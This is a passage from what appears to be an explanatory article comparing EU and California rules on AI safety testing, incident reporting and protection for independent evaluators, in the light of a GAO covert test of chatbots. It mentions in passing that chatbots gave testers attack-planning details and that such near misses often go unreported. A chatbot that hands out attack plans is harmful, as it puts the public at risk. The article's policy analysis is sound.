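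| After release | Keep monitoring, give independent evaluators free access, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation |

The EU requires more testing. California mostly requires developers to publish what they do, so a developer that tests little must disclose that but doesn't necessarily have to test more.

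The European code also includes a version of the safe harbor. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not accessing users' private data. The companies also may not normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. But they set the criteria for choosing these evaluators, and the access is for studying systemic risks. Mindgard's pictures would probably fall outside that scope, and covert testers do not apply for this access.

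Neither set of rules is a good fit for what GAO tested. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, but only if it happens in one of a few listed ways, such as through expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Advice to a person planning an ordinary bombing isn't on the list. The law also leaves out information that is publicly available in much the same form, and GAO described many of the details it got that way. The European code names four risks that companies must always examine: those same weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. It also tells companies to look for other dangers to public safety, so a conventional attack could count if it were serious enough.

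After release, the reporting duties mostly apply only once harm has occurred. If a chatbot gives someone an attack plan and nothing comes of it, the company generally doesn't have to tell either government. Regulators will therefore hear little about near misses, even though these would give the company time to fix the weakness before anyone got hurt.

Congress has not replaced the reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate homeland security committee when Democrats take control in January 2027, has promised that one of its first hearings will be about AI safety. She wants stronger safeguards before release, regular updates and reporting of illegal activity to the police. Mandatory pre-release testing is also possible, according to Homeland Security News Wire. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal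 introduced in September 2025 would go further, barring developers from releasing advanced models that had not gone through a Department of Energy testing program. Unless it passes before the new Congress begins, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Mandatory testing before release would still miss some of what GAO examined. A laboratory test can measure whether a model refuses, but not whether a company will notice a suspicious customer or suspend the account in time. The government would have to keep sending testers who pose as ordinary customers to check that. A requirement that companies report suspicious customers to the police would be harder to agree on, since OpenAI is already contesting a duty to warn in the lawsuits over the Canadian school shooting.
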